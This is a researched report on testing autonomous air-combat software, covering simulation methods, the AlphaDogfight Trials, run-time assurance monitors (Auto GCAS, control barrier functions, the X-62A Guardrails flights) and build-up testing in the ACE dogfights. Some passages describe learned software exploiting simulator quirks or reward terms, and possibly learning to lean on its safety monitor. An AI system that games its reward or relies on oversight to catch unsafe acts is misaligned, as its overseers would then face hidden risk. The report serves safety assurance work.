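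Halving works only if there is a single boundary. It would probably miss a small pocket of failures between 20 and 22 degrees. Practical tools sample more widely, but any finite sample can miss a narrow enough pocket. The Department of Defense also notes that the method needs sufficiently representative models, because a precise boundary found in a poor simulator may not exist in real flight.

Outlier search compares the results of many simulation runs and flags those far from the average or median. An outlier might come from a software fault, a simulator fault or a clever manoeuvre, so someone has to investigate it. All three are useful to find when testing predictability, because in each case the jet did something its testers would not have forecast. Outlier search is therefore one practical way to analyse unanticipated behaviour, as Directive 3000.09 requires. It misses faults that occur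 in most runs, because the faulty behaviour then looks normal.

In adversarial testing, simulated enemy forces, sometimes controlled by AI, probe the jet for weaknesses. This gives testers a list of specific failures and some idea of how they would affect the mission, but not how often the jet would fail in service. If the adversary beats the jet in 30 of 100 simulated fights, the jet would not necessarily lose 30% of its real ones, because the adversary was looking for fights it could win. The results also depend on assumptions about how an enemy behaves and how much it knows about the jet, and a real enemy may find an attack that the simulated one never tried.

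Testers can also randomly vary the simulated weather, terrain, sensor noise and responsiveness of the controls. The guidebook calls this automatic domain randomisation. Engineers also use it in training so that the software does not depend on the quirks of one simulated world. If they train and test the software on the same range of conditions, though, a good result shows little about how it will behave outside that range.

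Formal verification tries to prove that a mathematical model of the system has some property in every possible state, rather than testing a sample of states. According to the guidebook, this can require too many resources for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. It is therefore more practical for a small safety function than for a whole set of learned tactics.

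### Mixing real and simulated aircraft

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated parts in one exercise. "Live" parts are real people and systems, "virtual" parts are real people operating simulated systems, and "constructive" parts are simulated people operating simulated systems. A team might fly one real jet over an empty range while its software receives data about four simulated enemies and a pilot in a ground simulator acts as its flight leader. Testers learn how the real airframe and computers perform in a fight too crowded or dangerous to stage, and how the pilot works with the jet. The Department of Defense advises starting with mostly constructive parts and adding people and aircraft as the system matures.

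The method is technically complex, and its simulated parts may be inaccurate. It can also bypass important equipment. For example, simulated enemies reflect no radar waves, so the exercise does not test the jet's radar if engineers feed the enemies' positions straight to the tactical software. Delays in the data link can also make the jet react to where a simulated enemy was a moment ago. The guidebook's other methods for real aircraft include onboard monitors, tests of failure paths and instruments that record the software's internal workings.

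### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known simulated contest for air combat software is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest for eight teams. Each team's software flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. The laboratory supplied training opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest flew straight and level, others followed scripted rules, and the most advanced had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself.

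In the finals in August 2020, the teams fought the laboratory's opponents and then each other. Heron Systems, a company from outside the traditional defence industry, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Its software then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual reality headset. The software won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the jets first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively.

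Five wins out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the fights were independent, software that won only 55% of its fights against this pilot would win five in a row about 5% of the time. The fights also involved one pilot and one kind of engagement, under rules that suited the software.

One of the software's advantages was the information it received. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which also beat a weapons course graduate 5–0. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that this "perfect state information" was unrealistic. The laboratory designed the pilot's display to provide matching information, but the pilot had to read it from a headset, while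 the software received it as numbers 50 times a second.

Another advantage was the head-on gun attack, at which Heron's software excelled. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* likened its fights against other programs to "playing chicken". Training rules forbid human pilots to make such attacks in practice fights because the jets could collide, so Banger would have had little practice at making or countering them. The simulator had no such rule, and Pope and colleagues mention no penalty for a collision. As they describe it, a jet damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its own nose, and did the most damage at the closest range. A jet lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet.

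Their reward formulas explain how software comes to attack this way. Lockheed Martin's program switched among three learned policies. The reward for one favoured getting behind the opponent. For the other two, called "shooters", the designers replaced that term with a penalty that depended only on $\theta$, the angle in degrees between the jet's nose and the opponent:

$$r_\theta = -\left(\frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{4/9}$$

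The penalty is zero when the jet points straight at its opponent, whether it is behind the opponent or facing it, so the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Someone reading the formula could have predicted that they might attack head-on, but not when they would choose to.

When the same team moved its trained networks to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The software made 50 decisions a second, and the differences grew until some wins became losses. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so it cut the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two, and trained the software that way. This makes disagreements rarer but cannot rule them out, because two nearly equal outputs can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. The Department of Defense recommends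 testing the software on the aircraft's own type of computer, mainly to check that decisions arrive in time. The AlphaDogfight case suggests that testers should also compare the decisions themselves.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Much of the difference between simulated and real behaviour, known as the reality gap, comes from sensors. According to Search, the software on the X-62A received its opponent's data directly, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, so it did not have to find the opponent with sensors. Real sensors can produce megabits of data a second, and much of it may be misleading. Warning receivers report threats that do not exist, radars give ambiguous ranges, and infrared cameras lose targets against the sky. A jet without GPS may have to rely on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour, so its estimated position could be about 740 metres out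 after half an hour.

Timing adds to the gap between simulation and real flight. Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so testers must choose between realism and the larger batches of runs that a faster simulation allows. Reinforcement learning can also widen the gap, because training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including manoeuvres that work only because the simulator models the air or the engine incorrectly.

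Testers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with measurements from real tests. As with predictions of the jet's behaviour, they should write down the simulator's predictions before the flight, along with how close a match they need. They then fly the same conditions and compare both the average result and its spread, as the Department of Defense recommends. Suppose a simulator predicts that two jets will pass each other at an average distance of 300 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and that real flights have the same average but a standard deviation of 60 metres. If the safe minimum is 150 metres and the distances follow a bell curve, the jets would practically never come too close in the simulator but would do so about once in 160 passes in real flight.

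If the results disagree, engineers correct the model and rerun the earlier simulations. They also need new flights to check the correction, because a model adjusted to fit one set of flights will match that set. Even then, the simulator is valid only for conditions like those flown. A good match in gentle turns at high altitude does not justify trusting the simulator in a hard turn near the ground, and the most useful validation flights are often also the most dangerous.

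The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulations so that a developer's goals do not bias the results. It also recommends running the actual flight software in them when practical. Vendors may regard that software as their property, so programmes may have to negotiate access in their contracts. Gorton and colleagues describe moving from a training environment to a military simulator as a challenge in its own right, and call for common standards. Testing in a second simulator would be a useful check, because tactics that depend on a quirk of the first are likely to do worse there.

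### What recent research adds

Research from 2025 and 2026 has made it easier to vary what the software senses. In Tunnel, an open-source training environment of fewer than 300 lines of code, a simulated F-16 has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles through a tunnel four wingspans wide. Users can change the sensors, task and reward in days, whereas learning to modify an air combat simulator may take months. Researchers can therefore find out early whether, for example, a policy still works with a narrower field of view. However, Tunnel does not simulate a full air battle, and success in it is weak evidence of how a particular jet will fight.

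Dantas and colleagues tested how well software can imitate a pilot without some of the measurements a simulator supplies. They trained neural networks on 30 recordings of a Brazilian pilot flying a ground attack in an F-16 simulator. With all 16 available measurements, their best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's commands. Nine of the measurements were velocities and accelerations that an aircraft would have to estimate or compute. With only the seven that instruments report directly, the figure fell to 67%. For a simpler network with no memory of earlier moments, it fell from 73% to 32%. Adding artificial recordings improved the simpler network when measurements were missing, but made every network worse when all 16 were available.

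The same researchers evaluated their learned two-against-two tactics by asking pilots for their opinions of recorded fights, not by comparing the tactics with real flight data. They also could not compare their results directly with earlier work, because most other groups use closed simulators. Official guidance on these methods is still limited. The Department of Defense left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning out of the first release of its AI testing guidebook and deferred it to later editions.

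## Limiting the software in flight

Testers can simulate only some of the situations a combat jet will encounter, and their simulator may be wrong about a few of those. Engineers can therefore add a second, much simpler program before mission autonomy software flies a real aircraft. The second program overrides the first whenever the aircraft is about to break a limit. This technique, called run-time assurance, gives the jet an automatic form of abort authority. It also makes the jet somewhat more predictable, since testers who cannot predict its next turn may still be able to guarantee that it will stay above 5,000 feet.

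### The monitor, the backup and the switch

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the basic design. A complex controller pursues the mission. It could be a neural network, a search program or a human pilot. Between it and the flight controls are a monitor, a trusted backup controller and a switch, which repeat the same steps many times a second:

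1. Sensors and navigation equipment estimate the aircraft's state, such as its position, speed and attitude.
2. The complex controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be if it followed that command until the next check, and whether the backup could still keep it within its limits from there.
4. If the backup could, the switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

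The backup is usually a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. The system also needs a rule for handing control back, or the jet may switch between the two controllers several times a second.

If the monitor, backup and switch all work, no command from the complex controller can take the jet past a limit. Engineers therefore reserve the strictest verification for these three parts, which are small and have a single job. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. That would spare the CCA programme a lot of work each time a vendor revised its tactics.

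Testing alone could not provide the same assurance. Commercial aviation rules require the worst failures to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through test flights, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

The monitor reduces testing only for the limits it enforces. Testers still have to find out whether new tactics win fights, and software that pursued the wrong goal within its limits would never trigger the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend run-time assurance in addition to some confidence in the complex controller, not as a substitute for it.

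### When to pull up

A monitor has to act well before the jet reaches a limit. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, and its backup can pull up at 5 g. At 100 m above the ground, the jet has not yet crashed, but the backup can no longer pull up in time. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "constraint set" for all the states that currently break no rule. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the aircraft can keep obeying the rule indefinitely. The monitor has to keep the jet inside the safe set.

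The height the jet needs for its recovery is roughly

$$\Delta H = V t_d \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{(n-1)\,g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

Here $V$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the dive angle, $t_d$ the delay before the pull-up takes effect, $n$ the strength of the pull-up in g, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The formula uses $n-1$ because about one of the five g offsets the jet's weight, leaving about four to bend its path upwards.

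The jet is losing 100 m of height every second, so it sinks 50 m during a half-second delay. It then pulls up along an arc with a radius of about 1,019 m and loses another 137 m, for a total of 187 m. The true figure is 2 or 3 m smaller, because gravity offsets slightly less than one g while the nose is down. If the jet starts on its side or upside down, the time it takes to roll upright adds to the delay.

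The monitor compares this figure with the jet's height above the highest ground on its recovery path. If engineers add a margin of 50 m, the monitor acts at 237 m. At 600 m, the jet is about 3.6 seconds from that point, and the monitor lets the mission software's commands through. If the software starts to pull up and the dive eases to 10 degrees, the recovery needs only 33 m and the monitor never acts. If the jet is still diving at 30 degrees when it reaches 237 m, the backup takes over and levels the jet about 50 m above the ground.

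The monitor has to recalculate continually because the height needed to recover changes quickly. Recovery takes about 600 m from a 60-degree dive at the same speed, and about 650 m from a 30-degree dive at twice the speed.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Hundreds of F-16s carry a system that does much the same for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, Auto GCAS rolls the jet upright, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

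In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a very hard turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor, in another jet, radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had seen the problem in time and knew how to fix it, but he could only give orders to the student, who was unconscious.

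Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists three requirements for the system, in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions." Under the first, it must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Under the second, it must not disrupt low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Preventing collisions comes last because the system runs on every flight but has to act on very few, and an unnecessary 5 g pull-up in close formation could itself kill someone. The designers therefore have it wait until the last moment, although acting earlier would leave more room for error. The pilot can also override it.

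An uncrewed jet might justify a different balance, because its backup could pull up as hard as the airframe allows without injuring a pilot. Needless interventions would still be a problem in a fight, and an opponent who knew when the monitor acts could lure the jet low and wait for it to pull up.

The system has a long test record for combat autonomy. In 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) finished a test campaign that included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and resembled the ones pilots need in service, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence.

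Engineers had a working version by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of its accident data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed that analysis in 2003, found that it counted accidents but left out the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. Once he added the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Shapiro credits Mapes's work with persuading the Air Force to approve the system.

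Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and neither page dates its total. According to AFRL, crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves are good evidence that the system works, but confirming the 98% would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is about to start fitting it to two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

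### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot completely. Engineers call this kind of switching design a Simplex architecture. It is easy to understand, but if a jet fought close to its limits, the backup would keep taking control, often in the middle of an attack. The alternative is to change each unsafe command as little as possible. If the mission software commands a 7 g turn and the limit is 6 g, a switching monitor might abandon the turn and level the wings, while a correcting monitor would allow the turn at 6 g.

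Many correcting monitors use a control barrier function. This is a formula, $h(x)$, that turns the aircraft's state $x$ into one number, its safety margin. The safe set $C$ contains every state in which the margin is at least zero:

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

For a minimum altitude, $h$ could be the jet's height above that floor. The monitor limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

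The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes when the aircraft is in state $x$ and receives the command $u$. On the right, $\alpha$ is a function that engineers choose, which is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. The jet may therefore approach a distant limit quickly but has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. At the limit, the margin may not shrink at all.

The monitor then looks for the permitted command closest to the one it received:

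$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

In this formula, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the mission software requests, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the jet receives, and $\|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2$ measures the difference between a candidate command and the desired one. Because a command may combine quantities in different units, such as g and degrees of roll per second, engineers give each a weight. If the desired command already meets the condition, the difference is zero and the jet receives that command unchanged.

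As a simplified example, suppose the mission software commands a rate of descent directly and $\alpha(h)$ is 0.1 times $h$ per second. The jet may then descend at up to 100 m/s when it is 1,000 m above the floor, 20 m/s at 200 m, and 5 m/s at 50 m. If the software commands 60 m/s at 200 m, the monitor reduces the rate to 20 m/s, but it leaves a command of 15 m/s unchanged.

Real jets are harder to handle. A pilot or program commands g, which changes the rate of descent, which in turn changes the height. The command therefore has no immediate effect on $\dot h$, and the monitor has nothing to adjust. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, compare several remedies. One is to define a second margin:

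$$h_e(x) = \dot h(x) + \alpha(h(x))$$

In the example, $h_e$ is the unused part of the permitted descent rate. A jet 200 m above the floor and sinking at 15 m/s has 5 m/s left. The monitor can keep this second margin from shrinking too fast because pulling more g directly slows the descent.

The optimisation also assumes that the jet can carry out any command. Close to a limit, it might command 12 g from an airframe that can manage only 9 g. Engineers can cap the command at 9 g, or relax the safety condition when no achievable command satisfies it, but Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that either change loses the mathematical guarantee. They tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable, and tested them in simulation against both another aircraft and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. Most barrier-function controllers also react only to the current state, which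 makes them quick to compute, but their manoeuvres may be less efficient than those of a controller that plans ahead.

### Pushing the X-62A against its limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues believe they were the first to use barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, March 2026). They worked with the Air Force Test Pilot School and flew their system, Guardrails, on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024.

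Guardrails does not solve the optimisation above, because the version that respects a jet's physical limits becomes expensive to compute for a model as detailed as an aircraft's. It blends the pilot's command with a backup command instead:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The backup command is $u_b$. To find $h_I$, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre from the jet's current state and records the smallest margin along the way. If the simulated jet does not finish the manoeuvre in the time allowed, $h_I$ also falls below zero. The constant $\beta$ sets how gradually the backup takes over. If $\beta$ were 0.01 per metre, the backup would supply 5% of the command at a margin of 300 m, 37% at 100 m and all of it at zero. This method deals with the 12 g problem because the backup uses only commands that the jet can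 carry out.

The tests enforced three kinds of limit, first separately and then together:

| Limit | Setting | How the system enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the aircraft and pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Capped the commanded g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Blended in the backup |
| Geofence | A vertical boundary at the edge of the permitted airspace | Blended in the backup |

The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the jet away from the fence without bringing it closer to either altitude limit. In one test the jet banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 3.9 g, just under the g limit. At 200 m/s the turn would have a radius of about 1.1 km, so a jet heading straight for the fence would have to start turning at least that far away.

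The team flew 14 test points over five flights. In some, the pilot deliberately tested the limits by pulling hard on the stick, trying to climb above the ceiling and descend below the floor, or rolling towards the fence for about 25 seconds. In the last test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break all three kinds of limit over ten minutes. The jet never crossed the fence or an altitude limit. When the pilot turned away from a limit, he or she quickly regained control.

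Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points, although the measured load exceeded its limit several times by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the command, but the real jet responded to commands in a more complicated way than the simplified model predicted. The guarantee held for the model, which treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind, but did not quite hold for the aircraft. A lower cap would probably have removed the excess.

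The tests exposed other trade-offs. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control passed between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would have damped this motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The guardrails also began to act fairly far from the floor, which would take away airspace that might be useful to a fighter. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. No limit covered speed or angle of attack, so the system could stay within all its limits while the aircraft approached a danger they didn't cover. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

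Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of technology, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Fourteen points are also far too few to establish a failure rate.

A human pilot was at the controls throughout. The monitor treats a command the same way whoever sends it, so in principle this hardly matters. But the proof assumes that the desired command does not jump as the aircraft's state changes, and a program that switches abruptly between tactics could break that assumption. A program trained in simulation to break the limits would also test the monitor harder before the next flights, because it could try millions of attacks, while a pilot has time for only a few.

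Mission software might also learn to depend on its monitor. Engineers sometimes run a monitor, called a shield, during reinforcement learning so that the software can experiment without crashing. Unless the reward includes a penalty for each intervention, the software could learn to dive at the ground because the monitor always pulls it out. Testers should therefore record every intervention as a near miss by the mission software, even when the flight ends safely.

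### What can go wrong with a monitor

A monitor can miss a danger if its estimate of the aircraft's state is wrong. After half an hour without GPS, a jet's inertial navigation could be 740 m out. Over ground that rises one metre in five, the monitor would then look up the terrain height in the wrong place and could misjudge the jet's height above the ground by about 150 m. In the earlier dive, the monitor would act at a calculated height of 237 m, but the true height could be less than 90 m, and the jet would hit the ground. Engineers can widen the margin as the navigation error grows, but the monitor will then intervene needlessly more often. They can also give the monitor a separate sensor, such as a radar altimeter, so that one fault does not affect both the monitor and the mission software.

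Some limits are difficult to write as a formula. An aircraft can measure altitude, distance and g, but a rule such as "do not attack the wrong aircraft" depends on who is flying the other aircraft, which the jet may be unable to determine. A monitor could help with part of the requirement to stay within the commander's limits, for example by blocking a missile launch if the missile's predicted flight would leave the authorised area. After the launch, though, the monitor has no backup to switch to, unless someone can still steer the missile away or destroy it.

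The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. If damage or a heavy load limits the jet to a 4 g pull-up, recovering from the dive takes 232 m instead of 187 m, and a monitor still set for 5 g loses most of its 50 m margin. The backup also has to be suited to the specific danger. The level turn that kept the X-62A behind its fence could steer it into another aircraft, and Singletary and colleagues say that avoiding collisions would need a different backup.

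When a jet has several monitors, their corrections can conflict. One may command a climb away from the ground while another commands a descent to avoid an aircraft above. If the monitors adjust the commands in turn, the last one can undo the earlier corrections. A single monitor can instead use the smallest of all the margins, as Guardrails did, but it then needs one backup that keeps the jet within every limit at once. Lockheed Martin and the US government also took a combined approach, merging ground and air collision avoidance into one system, Auto ICAS.

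The Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, and its 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems lists several drawbacks. The technique makes the design more complex, and the monitor itself needs verification and validation. It also uses computing power and can slow the software, and in the 30-degree dive the aircraft loses 10 m of height with every extra tenth of a second of delay. The department calls defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, "a significant challenge". The benefits it lists include bolder exploratory flights, because the aircraft is more likely to survive a surprise.

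The guidebook suggests that monitors might use machine learning to detect anomalies, which seems to work against the main advantage of a simple monitor. A learned detector could detect odd behaviour that no written rule covers, but it would be as hard to verify as the software it monitors. It would be safer if the detector only raised alerts and the simpler monitor alone could take control.

The aviation industry has a standard for these systems, F3269, published by the international standards body ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) defines an architecture for aircraft that use functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf ones. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which engineers establish that a function is safe before it flies. The monitor,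 backup and other assurance components must still meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment requires, according to the scope published by the AI Standards Hub. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including people from the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explained the reasoning behind the revision while it was under way. The standard's title then referred to unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 title covers aircraft in general.

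An American programme that followed F3269 would still have to give its mission software the strictest scrutiny under Military Standard 882E, because an independent monitor alone does not lower that requirement when a fault could kill someone.

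## Building up to live dogfights

Once the software has done well in simulation and engineers have set limits on it, testers can let it fly a real jet. They begin with the safest flying that will teach them something and move in steps towards the most dangerous. Flight testers call this a build-up, and they used it long before software chose tactics. A new wing may start to shake violently above a certain speed, for example, so pilots approach that speed a little at a time. Between flights, according to a manual on such tests from AGARD, a NATO research body, engineers compare the data with their predictions, decide what to do if the two disagree, and choose the next flight.

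### Test points and stopping rules

A build-up consists of test points, each a planned manoeuvre under stated conditions. *Test Point Flow*, a guide for test teams, divides each point into phases. During the setup, the crew bring the aircraft to the right place and state. The procedure produces the data, and the recovery returns everyone safely to normal flying. The team writes entry and exit criteria for each phase in advance. In a dogfight, the procedure might begin only when both jets are at 20,000 feet and three miles apart, and both crews have reported they are ready.

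A test point also needs rules for stopping early. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies whose software flew the X-62A, gives two of the "knock-it-off" limits for the jet's dogfights. The X-62A had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

A test point can end safely and still be a reason to stop the build-up. Suppose the simulator predicts that the software will pass a crewed jet at 4,000 feet, give or take 300, and the real pass is at 2,900 feet. The pass was safe and within the rules, but the prediction was off by 1,100 feet. The same error in a pass planned for 2,000 feet would leave the jets 900 feet apart, closer than the limit allows, so the team should explain the error before trying a closer pass. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA, 1999) calls this cycle of prediction, flight and correction "model-test-model"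 or "predict-test-compare".

The method works best when behaviour changes gradually from one test point to the next. Small steps protect testers less with a neural network, because it may become dangerous without the warning signs that usually appear in the data for a wing.

Someone outside the test team also has to agree to the plan. At Edwards, the 412th Test Wing reviews a test's technical merits separately from its safety. In an older description of the safety review, published by the Society of Experimental Test Pilots (SETP), a board examines the build-up and the precautions, adds precautions if necessary, and rates the remaining risk as low, medium or high. Riskier tests need approval from a more senior officer. The colonel in charge of flying operations could approve low-risk tests, and the wing commander approved medium-risk ones. By 2019, squadron commanders could approve low-risk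 tests, and people from within the test unit could serve as independent safety reviewers (Air Force Test Center, 2019).

Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the X-62A flights were all low-risk by this measure, with each test point no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He credited the aircraft's "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The rating therefore reflects the aircraft's protections, and would have been just as low for bad software, provided the trips and the pilot could contain it.

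### The first flights, December 2022

Before any AI flew the X-62A, the Test Pilot School spent part of autumn 2022 checking those protections. The aircraft had just received new computers, and the early flights tested whether it still returned to its ordinary F-16 controls when the experimental system disconnected (Breaking Defense, *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*, 2023). These checks needed to come first because it would be too late to discover a broken safety trip while untested software was flying the aircraft.

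AFRL counts 12 flights under AI control between 1 and 16 December. Two programmes shared the aircraft. Software from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) flew dogfights, while software from AFRL's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, flew basic navigation tasks and fought at longer range. Every opponent was simulated, so the jet could not collide with one. Breaking Defense reports that the first two AI flights took place on 9 December, after a delay, and cites a programme manager's estimate of about eight flights for ACE and six for AFRL. Those add up to 14 rather than 12, perhaps because some flights served both programmes.

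The person in the front seat chose the software on a tablet, and the jet could switch to it at the push of a button. The safety pilot in the back was a specially trained F-16 instructor, and only three people were then qualified for the role. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied ACE software. According to Search, a team from the Air Force and MIT took a new type of neural network from project start to live flight within six months.

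DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but went straight to a full-size fighter, the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). This was reasonable on safety grounds because the X-62A, unlike a small drone, carried a pilot. It also gave engineers data on the aircraft they cared about, but it left them with one fewer chance to compare predictions with actual flight before flying a fighter.

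Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, reported no major problems in December but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish what differed or by how much, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the flights had to match the simulations before the team moved on.

### Facing a crewed F-16

ACE flew in December 2022, April 2023 and September 2023. It made 21 flights in total, according to an official Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). For two weeks in September, the X-62A flew dogfights against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot.

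The software had to learn the training rules missing from AlphaDogfight and how to avoid overstressing the jet, according to Defense News. For the flights, the Johns Hopkins laboratory built a software layer that connected every developer's program to the aircraft. The laboratory also supplied simulated weapons and coded the training rules and safety protocols, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Shield AI decided in advance that its software had to achieve a kill in more than 90% of the matches in which it attacked and be killed in fewer than 10% of those in which it defended. It also had to fly smoothly and aim accurately.

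The build-up in September went from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose passes. The officials did not explain this order, but it makes sense as a way to add risk gradually. When the software defends, the human pilot behind it can see its jet and controls much of the distance between the two. In an attack, the software controls how fast to close in. In a nose-to-nose pass, both jets close at once, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

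The jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. The officials did not specify whether this was the speed of one jet or the combined speed of both. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the jets flew at "Mach 2", but 1,200 miles per hour is more likely their combined speed, with each flying at about 600, since dogfights mostly take place below the speed of sound. At that closing speed, two jets pointed straight at each other would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and the 1,000 feet between their closest approach and the stopping limit that Shield AI describes in 0.6 seconds.

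The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights, with "nearly daily reprogramming". James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that engineers could load changes while the jet waited to take off, and that crews could switch between versions in the air (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

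Shield AI describes one such change. On early flights, pilots found that its software was too aggressive when closing in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance from the target, and engineers added it to the training. The company says later flights were more precise and safer. The build-up allowed the team to find this hazard at an easier stage and deal with it before the harder ones.

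An official in DARPA's video, quoted by The War Zone, reported "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. These rules cover matters such as minimum distances and when a pilot may shoot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* reports that the team also trained and tested the software to avoid collisions and keep a clear line of fire. Valpiani defined trust in ACE as following such norms while achieving the aims of the fight. He also acknowledged that the software did not always behave as the team expected. The clean record on the training rules is therefore only partial evidence that the software is predictable.

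Officials refused to disclose who won the dogfights, citing national security. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a DARPA briefing on contests between crewed and uncrewed fighters. "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," he said, according to DefenseScoop. He did not specify whether he meant the live fights. Hefron argued that the score mattered less than showing that the team could test such software safely. That is a fair point about controllability, and outsiders lose less by not having the score than by not having data on how closely the flights matched predictions.

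### Did the safety pilots ever step in?

Press reports differ from the official account on this point. Defense News wrote that the two pilots in the X-62A "never had to take over flying", and gave the total of 21 flights in the next sentence. Aerospace America reported that the pilots aboard each flight never had to take control from the AI. Kohler's article says only that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights", and DefenseScoop also limits its claim to the dogfights.

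Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights and reports that Hefron said pilots never had to take over during that period. Placing all 21 there is probably a mistake, because Kohler gives 21 as the total and The War Zone's dates for the 21 flights run to September 2023. But the magazine's report is still some evidence that Hefron did make the broader claim.

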